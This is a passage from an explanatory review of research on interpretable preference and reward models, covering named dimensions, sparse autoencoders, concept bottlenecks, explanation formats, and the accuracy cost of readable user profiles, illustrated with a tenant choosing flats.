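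Low coverage is not necessarily a problem, because much of what varies between two texts has no bearing on anyone's preferences. Principal components cover more of the variation but predict choices no better. The result for language-model answers is more worrying, because the named dimensions recovered only 14% of the variation that the best possible 15 dimensions would capture, compared with 58% for dilemmas and 47% for films. The named dimensions for these answers also overlapped heavily. The list includes practicality, actionability and efficiency as separate dimensions, and a reader might struggle to tell which one a weight belongs to.

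The list of dimensions for films has gaps that a percentage can't show. The text that the software embedded for each film named its director and leading actors, but none of the ten dimensions covers either, and none covers romance. Someone who will watch anything with a favourite actor would get a profile about action and humour, with no line about actors to correct. One reason may be that the researchers cut a longer list to ten by keeping the dimensions along which the films varied most, which are not necessarily the ones on which people's tastes differ most.

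The wording of a dimension can also discourage people from choosing one end. On the moral-dilemma list, the low end of "moral integrity" covers actions that may compromise a person's ethics "for convenience or gain". Few people will agree that they downplay moral integrity, even if their choices suggest they do. The prompt specified qualities that different people value differently, but the list still included this one. Wojtowicz and colleagues also wrote a stricter prompt, which requires that real people actively prefer each end, but they didn't use it in the experiments.

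A language model generated all of these names by suggesting possible reasons for people's choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the dimensions may inherit the language model's biases, and they did not check the dimensions against an independent list.

### Finding the features first and naming them afterwards

Another approach is to find patterns in the options first and name them afterwards. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) do this in *What's In My Human Feedback?* for the datasets of paired chatbot answers that developers use to train reward models. They subtract one answer's embedding from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small network must rebuild each difference from 32 numbers, only about four of which may be non-zero. The restriction tends to make each number, or feature, represent one recurring kind of difference.

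A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes what distinguishes the answers. A second language model tests the description by judging which answer fits it better in each of 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues keep a feature only if these judgements correlate significantly with the feature's values. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each feature affects which answer people chose, holding the difference in length constant.

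Across seven datasets, the features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. A reward model with no readable parts scored 0.766, so the features captured about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. They captured 84% of the advantage available from the embeddings, which suggests that much of the shortfall comes from the embeddings rather than from reducing them to 32 features.

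Some evidence also suggests that the features resemble people's own reasons. In the Community Alignment dataset, some annotators explained why they preferred an answer. At least one active feature matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. The 33.3% baseline is high because many explanations are vague enough to match almost anything.

This vocabulary depends on which differences appear in the data. If every pair of listings shown to the tenant contained two quiet flats or two noisy ones, noise would not become a feature, and no method could find a preference about it. Movva and colleagues call the differences that do occur measurable preferences, and found that they are largely determined by how developers generate the answers. In one dataset, the answers came from 21 language models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness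 to engage. In another, the answers came from a single model instructed to reflect diverse values, and they differed more in content. The method also misses whatever the embedding doesn't represent. Movva and colleagues expect that to include whether an answer is correct, so they removed questions with objectively right answers.

An accurate label can still lead to a wrong inference about why people prefer some answers. In Community Alignment, annotators were 34 percentage points less likely to prefer answers that emphasised sustainability. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to those conversations, so the annotators were apparently rejecting answers that strayed from the question. A profile might misreport this as a dislike of environmentalism, even though three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the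 left.

Each person can also have their own weights for the features. Annotators disagreed most about whether an answer should use paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most strongly preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Movva and colleagues gave each person their own weight for this feature, starting from the average and adjusting it with up to 16 of the person's conversations. AUC on the person's other conversations rose by up to 1.1%, and it rose faster when the feature was especially strong in the training examples.

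The gain is modest, but a designer can see exactly what the system has personalised. Movva and colleagues recommend tailoring formatting but not political features, so that the system doesn't tell people only what they already believe. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so developers can change the reward by adjusting a feature's weight.

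Eldagla and colleagues found even less to personalise in the same dataset, Community Alignment. Their method uses one direction shared by everyone, plus a deviation from it for each person. Removing the personal deviations changed held-out accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, both overall and for people who had made at least 250 comparisons. On a second dataset, PRISM, personal terms brought no reliable benefit either.

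The method could find personal preferences when they were strong. With simulated people who had known and conflicting tastes, a person's own direction predicted their choices 40 points better than another person's direction did. The method may have missed weaker preferences, or ones that the embedding represents differently. The two studies may also disagree less than they seem to. Movva and colleagues estimated one number per person, for a feature they had already identified as divisive, while Eldagla and colleagues mostly estimated five to twenty numbers per person without that guidance.

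The null result raises the question of whether some of what looks like a personal profile in weights to words is just what most people think, especially on moral dilemmas. Wojtowicz and colleagues compared each participant's model with other models of the same participant, not with a single model fitted to everyone.

### Attributes chosen in advance

Researchers can also choose the named dimensions themselves. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) starts with 19 attributes. Nine are features of writing style, such as politeness, sarcasm and verbosity, and ten are the basic human values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, tradition and achievement.

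A large language model rewrites a comment at several levels of an attribute, such as politeness, with instructions to keep everything else the same. Because each version is written to a specified level, nobody has to label which of two versions is politer. These pairs train a small model to recognise politeness, and the process repeats for each attribute. A larger model then predicts which of two comments a Reddit community voted up, combining its own analysis of the text with the output of the 19 small models. It gives each small model an attention weight that shows how much that model contributed to the prediction.

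The resulting profiles are plausible. Verbosity matters most in a forum where historians answer questions, and sarcasm matters most in a forum for stories about obeying foolish orders to the letter. However, the profiles describe communities rather than individual people.

Averaged over 45 communities, the model predicted 84.9% of votes correctly. The same system without any attributes reached 83.7%, so nearly all of the model's accuracy comes from the part that has no names. GPT-4o scored 57.9%, but it had not trained on these communities' votes, so the model's lead over it is weak evidence of what the attributes contribute.

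The attention weights are also less informative than the weights in the tenant's formula. They are always positive and add up to 1, so a high weight for sarcasm doesn't show whether the community likes sarcasm or hates it. The training also gradually hides the attributes until the main model can work without them, which saves computing later. A profile built from the attention weights may therefore describe how the model learned better than how the finished model predicts.

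Li and colleagues say their 19 attributes leave out some things that matter, such as factual correctness. They also didn't have people directly check what the small models had learned.

A concept-bottleneck reward model closes the route around the names. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, the only way an answer can affect the reward is through ten concept scores:

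reward = w₁(prompt) × c₁(prompt, answer) + … + w₁₀(prompt) × c₁₀(prompt, answer)

Each c is the answer's score on a concept such as helpfulness, safety or readability. Each w is the weight of that concept for the prompt, so safety might have a high weight for a question about medicines and a weight near zero for a request for a limerick. The weights depend on the prompt, not the person, so a personal profile would need another set of weights.

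The researchers picked the ten concepts, but a judge based on GPT-4o supplied the labels that define them by choosing which of two answers was more helpful, safer and so on. Requesting the most informative labels first made the concept scores accurate sooner, but accuracy in predicting preferences stayed about the same. A developer who measured only how accurately the model predicts preferences would have no reason to collect better labels, even though the model's readability depends on them.

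### When the name and the direction disagree

All these methods use a language model to connect words to numbers, and different language models connect them differently. Eldagla and colleagues gave two language models identical instructions to write pairs of texts that differ in one concept, and took the average difference in embedding as the concept's direction. The cosine between the two models' directions was 0.95 for creativity, 0.76 for confidence and −0.25 for repetition. A person described as disliking repetition using one model's direction could therefore be described as liking it using the other's. Chance variation can't explain this, because directions from two halves of the same model's texts agreed closely, and the texts looked right on inspection.

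Weights to words might be less vulnerable to disagreement between language models, since its language model judges real options instead of inventing texts. But Wojtowicz and colleagues used one language model for all the judgements, so their experiments couldn't have exposed such a disagreement. Repeating the scoring stage with a second model would test for it with little extra work.

Different names can also share a direction. Eldagla and colleagues built a library of 11 concepts and found that it had only about three and a half independent directions of variation. The directions for "safety" and "values" had a cosine similarity of 0.98. A profile that listed both would split one preference across two lines, much as the tenant's model split one between balconies and top floors.

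When software learns the concepts and the preferences together, the scores can stop measuring what their names describe. A "readability" score might rise for long answers only because people tend to choose them. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, call this leakage and propose ways of measuring it. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is often necessary, because lists of concepts are normally incomplete and a model that can use nothing else will predict badly.

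An incomplete list of named dimensions makes corrections risky. Suppose a model scores a flat 2 points too high for quietness and 2 points too low for something missing from the list, such as smell. The errors cancel and the total is right. If the tenant corrects the quietness score, the total becomes 2 points too low.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, measured how often corrections backfire in models that identify birds from photographs. Each model used 50 named concepts, such as wing colour, plus some unnamed numbers. The researchers had trained the models to do well once every concept was corrected. But when they corrected the concepts one at a time, predictions were at some point worse than before any correction in 91.2% of the sequences they tried. Penalising harmful steps during training cut the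 figure to 51.4% and made the remaining harm much smaller, with almost no change in overall accuracy. Corrections backfired more often when the named concepts left out more of what distinguishes the species.

The closest equivalent for the tenant is correcting a fact about a flat, such as how noisy its street is. A tenant who tells the software that it has overestimated how much they value quiet is changing a weight, and the bird experiments did not test that kind of correction.

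## Do people understand weights, rules or examples best?

Charts, trees and named dimensions describe the model itself. A designer could instead show the tenant examples of the model's choices, such as the flat it would pick from each week's listings, and let the tenant work out the weights.

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, divide explanations of a reward function into feature-based and behaviour-based ones. Feature-based explanations give all the features and weights, a subset of them, or abstractions that group related features. Behaviour-based explanations show what the reward function leads to. They include demonstrations, summaries of an agent's behaviour, and decomposed rewards, which divide the reward for one decision among its components. The tenant's model could be explained in any of these ways.

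| Form | What the tenant might see |
|---|---|
| All weights | A minute of commuting is worth €10 a month, and a balcony is worth €100 |
| Subset | A minute of commuting is worth €10 a month |
| Abstraction | Location and comfort together matter a little more than rent |
| Demonstration | From this week's list, the model would choose flat B |
| Summary | The model's choices from the ten lists where choosing well mattered most |
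| Decomposed reward | Flat B beats flat A by 1.5 points: −2 for rent, +2.5 for the commute, +1 for the balcony |

Seeing the model pick flat B doesn't show whether the commute or the balcony decided it, just as the tenant's own choices don't. A decomposed reward shows which one did for one pair of flats. In two user studies, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) compared decomposed rewards with HIGHLIGHTS, a method that summarizes an agent's behavior by showing it in the situations where its decision matters most. Decomposed rewards were generally more useful for identifying an agent's priorities, but the summaries also helped when the agents' priorities differed only slightly.

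### Four tests of understanding

People can feel that they understand an explanation without being able to use it, so Sanneman and Shah propose four tests:

- in free response, the person describes in their own words what the agent is trying to achieve;
- in feature selection, they pick the features that the reward function uses;
- in preference prediction, they judge which of several behaviours the agent would prefer;
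- in best demonstration, they perform the task as well as they can by the agent's standards.

Researchers score the demonstration by its regret, the reward it loses compared with the best possible one. Because the size of the regret depends on the task, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, rescale it:

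score = 1 − (R(best) − R(person)) / (R(best) − R(worst))

R is the total reward under the function the person is trying to understand. A score of 1 means a perfect demonstration and 0 the worst possible one.

Suppose the owner of the cup-carrying robot asks a guest to show, in two moves, what the robot should do. Under the simple reward function, the route over the tiles earns 9, the route over the rug earns 7, and the worst option, stepping onto the rug and back, earns −2. A guest who carries the cup over the rug has a regret of 2 and a score of 1 − 2/11, or about 0.82, which is high for someone who has missed the one thing the owner wanted to avoid.

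Asking about features would reveal this mistake. Sanneman and colleagues ask people to rank features by importance, then split both that ranking and the true one into pairwise comparisons, such as "noise matters more than parking". The score is the number of comparisons the two rankings share, divided by the number of distinct comparisons across the two. If the true order is noise, daylight, parking and a person swaps the last two, the rankings share two of four distinct comparisons, so the score is 0.5.

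Understanding a model's features seems to be partly separate from understanding its behaviour. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) tested four measures of how closely a person's reward function matches an agent's. A factor analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together, found two components. One reflected agreement about features and weights, and the other reflected agreement about what to do. A designer who uses only one kind of test could therefore miss a serious misunderstanding.

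### How much of the reward function to show

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared many kinds of explanation for reward functions with different numbers of features. People understood less and had a higher workload when there were more features. Direct information about the reward worked well at every level of complexity, but people who received all or nearly all of it reported a higher workload. Abstractions helped people understand the reward better than the remaining kinds of explanation did. When the reward function had many features, abstractions also came with a lower workload and better ratings.

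Abstractions therefore become more useful as the number of features grows, mainly because they save effort. A tenant can easily read three weights, but a profile with thirty could start with headings such as "location" and "condition of the building" and let the tenant open each one to see its weights.

Grouping works only if the groups suit the reward function. Sanneman and colleagues generated theirs with the information bottleneck, a method that looks for groups that maximise

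I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z)

Here X stands for the features, Y for the reward, and Z for the group that the person sees. I(Y; Z) measures how many bits of information the groups keep about the reward, and I(X; Z) measures how many they keep about the features. A larger β (unrelated to the reliability parameter) favours fewer, coarser groups.

Sanneman and colleagues tested the groups on 51 people, using a five-by-five grid in which each square had a reward between −1 and 1. Participants saw a map that merged the squares into at most eight regions, then ranked features and planned a route. Some maps merged squares with similar rewards, while others merged squares by position. Dividing the grid into five vertical strips, for example, gives about 2.3 bits (log₂ 5) of information about a square's position, but may give hardly any about its reward. They call the error caused by merging "distortion" and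 measure it as the mean squared error of the best possible guess at each square's reward from its region.

Distortion lowered both measures of understanding. According to a statistical model of the results, routes were close to perfect with no distortion and scored about 0.58 at a distortion of 0.2. Some of this drop is inevitable, because people can't see which squares are better on a map with a single region. But a designer can reduce distortion without adding regions. If the tenant's model depends on travel time, the group "under 20 minutes from work" distorts it less than "in the northern districts" and is no harder to read.

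Complexity raised workload in the combined grid data, but the link was not significant when the grid whose rewards changed smoothly from square to square was analysed alone. A second experiment, with 47 people, attached rewards to colours. Distortion again lowered the feature rankings, but it was not significantly related to people's demonstrations. The maps of colour groups were harder to read, and Sanneman and colleagues warn that abstractions must be presented carefully. Sanneman adds that the right abstractions depend on the domain, the context and the user.

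### What people do with weights and rules

In *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 24 students thought aloud while using a list of weights and a decision tree that explained a neural network's classifications. In one task, they predicted the network's answer. In the other, a counterfactual task, they had to reverse the answer by changing one attribute as little as possible.

Some students who had the weights did rough arithmetic, multiplying values by weights and ignoring small terms. Others ignored the numbers and looked at which attributes seemed high and whether each counted for or against an answer. Students who had the tree followed its branches. To reverse an answer, some students with the weights worked backwards from the total and divided by a weight, while others changed an attribute they remembered as influential. Students with the tree usually moved a value across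 the threshold at the top or bottom of the tree. Students with either explanation sometimes repeated a change they had made before.

A larger experiment gave 340 people weights, rules or a random alternation of the two. The network classified wines by quality or mushrooms by whether they were edible, but the screen called the answers only "Type 1" and "Type 2", so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew. Each person made 40 predictions and 40 changes, some with the explanation on screen and some from memory. These are the clearest differences:

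| Task | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting mushrooms, explanation visible | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predicting wines, from memory | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Reversing the answer for a wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

The mushroom data had more nonlinear relationships, which suit a tree, and the mushroom tree was also slightly smaller. The wine data suited a weighted sum. Differences like these may partly explain why earlier comparisons of weights and rules reached conflicting results.

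Rules were hard to remember. When the tree was hidden, people's scores fell by 15 percentage points on mushrooms and 11 on wines, whereas hiding the weights made no significant difference. Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that weights are easier to internalise. That is plausible, but people saw the network's answer after every prediction, so they could also learn from the examples, and no group worked without any explanation. On mushrooms, the weights didn't help much even when visible. Another 300 recruits failed a comprehension check and took no further part, so the figures describe only people who could already read the display.

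To examine the strategies, Bin Rawshan and colleagues built CoXAM, a computer simulation of their participants. It values each strategy by its chance of success minus a penalty for the time it takes, and learns to pick those with a high value. After they fitted the simulation to each person's answers, its average accuracy across the experimental conditions followed the human results closely for predictions and less closely for changes.

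In the simulation, rough arithmetic with the weights got only 48.1% of the wine predictions right, no better than guessing. Judging by the attributes' direction and apparent size got 73.3%. For mushrooms, where the numbers were easier to handle, arithmetic was the better method, at 62.7% against 52.8%. The test screen showed the weights without multiplying them by the values. These simulated estimates suggest that doing the multiplication for the reader would help. For example, a profile could show the tenant that flat B's commute is worth €250 a month more than flat A's.

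People may have scored low on reversing an answer even when they read the explanations correctly, because the tree and the weights only approximated the network. Moving a value just past a printed threshold could leave the network's answer unchanged. In the simulation, larger changes succeeded more often. People with rules made smaller changes than people with weights, probably because they were aiming for the exact thresholds.

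Software can also work out what would put flat A ahead and show the tenant a counterfactual, such as "flat A would win if flat B cost over €150 more". *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared decision trees, counterfactuals, plain-language explanations and similar past cases for people working with an AI agent. It reports benefits from counterfactuals and shortcomings in confidence scores. The benefits from counterfactuals are compatible with the poor scores on wines, because reading a counterfactual is much easier than producing one.

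### Telling people what a robot has not learned

Someone teaching a robot may not need to see all of its weights. They mainly need to know which ones are wrong or uncertain. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person showing a robot how to carry coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on the cup.

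Merker and colleagues represent this by giving each feature its own reliability parameter:

P(path) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + … + βₖθₖφₖ)

φ is a feature's total along the path, θ is the weight the person gives it, and β is how reliably they attend to it. If β is zero for the laptop, the laptop's weight doesn't affect the person's movements, so the demonstrations contain no information about that weight. The software looks for features that vary more across the demonstrations than they would if the person had been attending to them. The robot then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations.

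Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm, which they guided by hand. Each person gave new demonstrations under three conditions: after no feedback, after watching the robot carry the mug using what it had learned so far, and after hearing a sentence that named the uncertain feature. The researchers fitted a reward function to the new demonstrations and a fixed set of earlier ones, then measured the quality of the paths it selected.

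| Feedback | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| None | −0.018 |
| Watching the robot | −0.016 |
| Named feature | +0.021 |

The named feature did significantly better than either alternative, but the effect is small relative to the scale, which spans 1 from the worst available path to the best.

Better demonstrations may not be the main reason for the gain. After naming the laptop, the software assumed that people were now attending to it, so it estimated the laptop's weight from the new demonstrations and the other weights from the old ones. Without this adjustment, the same demonstrations lowered the reward by 0.017. When the researchers applied the adjustment in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Much of the sentence's benefit came from changing how the software interpreted what people did next.

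The sentence did affect people's attention. Participants who heard it overwhelmingly reported emphasising the named feature, and their paths varied more on the other features. After watching the robot, they often misidentified the feature that needed work. This is good evidence that an example of a model's behaviour can be a poor way to find out what is wrong with the model, even when the person knows exactly what the behaviour should be.

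But people didn't clearly prefer the sentence. Five chose it, five chose watching the robot, and two chose no feedback. Workload didn't differ significantly. One person who liked watching said it was easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory". Naming the feature and then showing the path might satisfy both groups, but the experiment didn't include that combination.

In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) tested showing people the same kind of sentence before preference questions. Twelve people chose between pairs of simulated robot paths, answering ten questions for each of two tasks in every condition. The researchers varied whether people saw the sentence, and whether the software initially relied on the flawed demonstrations or treated the uncertain feature's weight as unknown. Showing the sentence and treating the weight as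 unknown each significantly improved the learned reward, and each helped more when combined with the other.

The sentence also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose easier to understand, and it reduced workload. It didn't significantly improve people's sense that they could express what the robot needed to learn, and their overall rankings of the conditions showed no significant preference.

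The software assumes that a person who has read the sentence compares the paths on the named feature alone. Their answers can then show that the robot should keep away from people, but not how much this matters compared with keeping the mug upright. This drawback appeared in simulations when only one feature was uncertain, as the learned reward peaked after a few questions and then declined. One participant noticed it too, and was not "sure how much to prioritize [the feature] over the other factors".

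The tenant would have the same problem. If asked to consider only balconies, they might always choose the flat that has one, whether a balcony is worth €50 or €500 a month to them. Asking only about balconies is a good way to start, but finding out how much one is worth takes questions in which the flat with the balcony also costs more. Merker and colleagues suggest asking people to consider more features as the robot becomes more certain, but leave open when to do so.

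### From someone else's preferences to one's own

The best form for the tenant depends on what they want to do. Weights converted into euros suit a tenant who wants to check a trade-off, because they can dispute each price. A decomposed reward or a short tree would probably work better for following a single decision, provided that it stays on screen. Demonstrations suit preferences that people can recognise but struggle to describe, such as how closely a robot should pass them. If something looks wrong, a named feature gives them a better idea of what to correct.

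In the experiments behind this advice, people worked with preferences that were not their own. The grid rewards were arbitrary, the wines and mushrooms had anonymous labels, and Merker and colleagues told participants what the robot should care about. Researchers need this kind of setup to score answers against a known truth, but it leaves out what is distinctive about reading a model of one's own preferences.

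A tree built from a tenant's own preferences may be easier to remember than one about mushrooms, because a tenant who hates long commutes already knows it. But tests of understanding become less reliable, because a tenant could predict most of the model's choices without reading the profile, just by thinking about which flat they would take. Their score would then show how well the model matches them, but little about whether they understood it.

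Researchers could distinguish tenants who understand the profile from those who answer from their own taste by asking about flats that the model and the tenant would rank differently. Suppose the model assigns a balcony a value of €250 a month and the tenant doesn't care about balconies. If two flats differ only in that one has a balcony and costs €100 more a month, a tenant who answers from their own taste will predict that the model ranks the cheaper flat higher. Only a tenant who has understood the profile will predict that it ranks the flat with the balcony higher.

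## How much accuracy does a readable version give up?

How much accuracy the tenant loses when a profile leaves out the balcony depends on the standard of comparison.

### Measuring the loss

As an earlier example showed, a profile that omits the balcony ranks flat B below flat C, which costs €950 and is just as close to work but has no balcony.

| | Full model | Profile without the balcony |
|---|---|---|
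| Flat A | −12 | −12 |
| Flat B | −10.5 | −11.5 |
| Flat C | −11 | −11 |

The full model and the profile order two of the three pairs the same way, so their agreement is 67%. They differ on B and C, and therefore on which flat is best. An agent acting on the profile would rent flat C, which the full model scores half a point below flat B. This loss is the regret of acting on the profile, and at €100 a point it is €50 a month. Agreement counts every reversed pair equally, whereas regret depends on how much a mistake costs. Leaving out the balcony might reverse hundreds of pairs on a long list of flats, but it could never cost the tenant more than €100 a month.

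Agreement and regret are both measured against the full model, while held-out accuracy is measured against the tenant's own choices. If the tenant prefers C to B, and both to A, the profile gets all three pairs right and the full model gets only two. A readable version that departs from the full model can therefore match the person's preferences better. This is most likely when the software has few choices to learn from, because a short list of weights is easier to estimate than a long one.

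Intelligibility is harder to measure than accuracy. The easiest way is to count the model's parts, such as weights, leaves or words. But a model with few parts can still be hard to understand, as even a four-level tree that sorts images of digits can baffle its designers. Asking people to predict the model's choices tests understanding more directly, but it requires an experiment for every new kind of profile.

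Once a designer has chosen a measure of each, the trade-off can take the form of a loss plus a penalty on complexity:

total cost = L(m) + λ × C(m)

L(m) is the error of a readable model m, C(m) is its complexity, and λ sets how much error the designer will accept to make the model simpler. Suppose L(m) counts the model's mistakes in 100 held-out choices, and C(m) counts the lines in the tenant's profile.

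| Lines in the profile | Mistakes | Total cost, λ = 5 | Total cost, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 30 | 35 | 32 |
| Rent, commute | 18 | 28 | 22 |
| Rent, commute, balcony | 15 | 30 | 21 |

The balcony line prevents three mistakes, so it is worth including if the penalty per line, λ, is two mistakes but not if it is five. Bewley and Lecue's reward trees use a fixed penalty per leaf in the same way. The tenant's choices can't determine λ, because it depends on how the profile will be used. A tenant skimming suggestions may want two lines, while one whose agent signs leases should probably accept a third.

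### Compressing a rater into a list of values

Free text has no obvious equivalent of a line or a leaf, so researchers have mostly measured what it loses. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurement. It uses ratings on which people reasonably disagree, such as whether a comment is hateful. One language model reads some of a rater's answers and writes a list of values and beliefs the rater may hold. A second model, the decoder, uses that list to predict the rater's answers to other questions.

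The researchers trained only the decoder. Training the first model as well might have improved the predictions, but it could also have led that model to write text that the decoder could use but people couldn't understand. For comparison, they trained other decoders that received the rater's original answers, the rater's demographic details, or no information about the rater.

They then measured the usable information in each description of a rater, which is the amount by which it lowers the decoder's average penalty on new answers. The penalty is the same one used to fit the tenant's weights, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the decoder gives the right one these probabilities:

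| What the decoder reads | Probability | Penalty | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the rater | 50% | 0.693 | 0 |
| The profile | 70% | 0.357 | 0.336 |
| The rater's answers | 80% | 0.223 | 0.470 |

The profile preserves 72% (0.336/0.470) of the usable information in the answers, meaning the information this particular decoder can extract. A better decoder might extract more from the same text.

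On the four large datasets, the profiles preserved between 71% and 94%. The other columns show how often the decoder's top prediction was right.

| Dataset | Nothing | Profile | Answers | Information preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US political and social opinions | 52.0% | 60.3% | 62.3% | 74% |
| Hate speech | 70.5% | 74.8% | 76.3% | 76% |
| Toxic conversations | 71.8% | 75.7% | 77.0% | 71% |
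| Moral judgements | 59.2% | 77.3% | 77.9% | 94% |

Replacing a rater's answers with a readable list lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. The 94% overstates how accurate the method is for actual people, for whom the figure is about three-quarters. Each "rater" in the moral judgements data is a single value, right or duty, which naturally suits a written description.

These figures also depend on which model writes the profile. The ones above come from Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the smaller Gemma 2 27B wrote the profiles, the share was still 76% for opinions but fell to 33% for hate speech. For toxic conversations it was −36%, so the decoder did worse with the profile than with nothing. Newer language models would probably write better profiles than these, but a designer can't assume that a fluent list of values contains useful information.

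The comparison may also favor the profiles. According to the technical notes, the model writing the profile read all of the answers set aside for that purpose, while the decoder read at most 32 of them, or 16 for toxic conversations. Raters in the toxicity data labelled an average of about 400 conversations each, so their profiles usually drew on far more evidence than the decoder had. The share preserved would probably be lower if both had read the same answers.

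A high share also doesn't mean that the profile captures most of what matters to the person. Even with 32 answers to read, the decoder got more than a third of the opinion questions wrong. The share is also unreliable when the answers contain little usable information. It was 220% on a small dataset of preferences between chatbot replies, where the answers lowered the penalty by 0.009 and the profiles lowered it by 0.020, both too small to give a meaningful ratio.

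### Accurate without being personal

A profile can predict someone's answers well even if it was written about somebody else. Sorensen and colleagues chose, from 100 of the profiles, the eight that together best covered the raters, then assigned each new rater the one that fitted their known answers. For opinions, these eight stock profiles preserved 77% of the information, slightly more than individual profiles did. For toxic conversations, they preserved 93%, against 71% for individual profiles. Most raters in these two datasets apparently fall into a few broad types, such as people with a high tolerance for offensive language. A person's profile could therefore describe their type accurately but include little that is specific to them.

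Demographic details were a poor substitute for the profiles in most of the data, with almost no usable information about hate speech or toxicity. On opinions they carried slightly more information than the profiles, mainly because political ideology predicts political answers. Combining the profile with demographics matched the result for 32 answers, so adding demographics, which are also readable, recovered what the profile had lost. But people may object to the demographic description if they don't want software to treat them as, for example, a typical conservative.

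The researchers also tested whether the decoder uses the words in their ordinary sense. For each question, they picked the two profiles whose predictions differed most and asked a language model to match each profile with its prediction. For a question about whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine, one profile stressed the collective good and the other stressed individual liberty. The language model matched between 80% and 96% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance. This is good evidence that the decoder isn't relying on a hidden code, but weak evidence about how well people would understand the profiles, because no people took part and the pairs were the easiest to tell apart.

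Sorensen and colleagues left open, for future work, whether people feel well represented by their profiles. People may not always feel that way, because several sets of values can explain the same answers, and the researchers acknowledge that the first model may choose among them arbitrarily. The prompt also told that model it could speculate as long as it was exhaustive. If two explanations lead to the same predictions, they get the same information ratio, even if the rater would recognise only one of them.

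### What text profiles cost in recommendation

Recommender systems are a harder test, because they have to pick a few items from thousands. Ramos and colleagues (2024) got an encouraging early result. They had a language model summarise each person's reviews in a profile, and trained a second model to predict star ratings from the profile. For films, the typical error (root mean square) was 0.94 stars, against 0.925 for matrix factorisation, a standard method that represents each person and film as a list of numbers. For hotels and other places on TripAdvisor, it was 0.80 against 0.79.

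*Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* confirmed these results, with errors of 0.95 for films and 0.81 for TripAdvisor. In a separate comparison on films, profiles had an error of 1.06 stars, compared with 1.04 for the reviews they were based on. Judged by ratings alone, the readable version gives up almost no accuracy.

The reproduction then tested the model on ranking. For each of 200 people, the model ranked 100 films, only one of which the person had reviewed. Random ranking would place the reviewed film ahead of half the others on average. The profile model placed it ahead of 54% when given only film titles, and 51% when given titles and descriptions. Ranking by popularity placed it ahead of 70%, and a version of matrix factorisation trained for ranking placed it ahead of 81%.

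The model had mostly learned how generously each person rated films. Only 4% of the variation in its predictions came from the match between a particular profile and a particular film, or 16% when its input also included descriptions. The rest came from some people rating everything higher and some films getting higher ratings from everyone. That is enough to predict ratings of films that people have already chosen to watch, so using text seemed to lose little accuracy because the task required little knowledge of anyone's taste. The researchers blame the training objective rather than the text, since matrix factorisation trained on ratings also reached only 55%.

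In *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization*, Tan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write user profiles that help with ranking. They gave the model one reward when the embedding of its profile was closer to the next item the person bought or reviewed than to other items, and another when it picked that item from a short list using only the profile. They trained it on clothing purchases, then tested it on other kinds of products.

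These profiles were better for finding items than the histories they summarised. A fixed embedding model ranked each person's next book among 99 random ones. The book came in the top ten 47% of the time with the profile and 26% with the full history. Adding the ten most recent items to the profile raised the figure to 52%. But when a language model had to predict how many stars the person would give, the profile was much worse than the full history, with an average error of 1.54 stars for books against 0.86. A likely reason is that the history includes the person's past ratings, while the profile was written to summarise their interests and leaves out how generously they rate.

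The raw history is also a weak baseline, because a general-purpose embedding model isn't designed to process a long list of purchases. When Tan and colleagues trained the embedding model within each domain and compared it with conventional recommenders, the advantage disappeared. Their method put the next item in the top ten 52% of the time on average, compared with 58% for the best conventional recommender. On a measure that gives more credit for higher positions, the two were about level.

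The loss of accuracy can be much larger for other kinds of taste. In *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had AI models describe film trailers, photographs of clothes and recordings of songs, and combined the descriptions of each person's items into a profile. They compared seven standard recommenders with versions that used the profile. Their main measure, NDCG, is 1 when all the relevant items are at the top of the list.

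| Items | Standard recommenders | Using the text profile | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.49–0.51 | 0.46–0.50 | 3–6% |
| Clothes | 0.22–0.27 | 0.20–0.22 | 3–18% |
| Songs | 0.36–0.46 | 0.31–0.34 | 9–32% |

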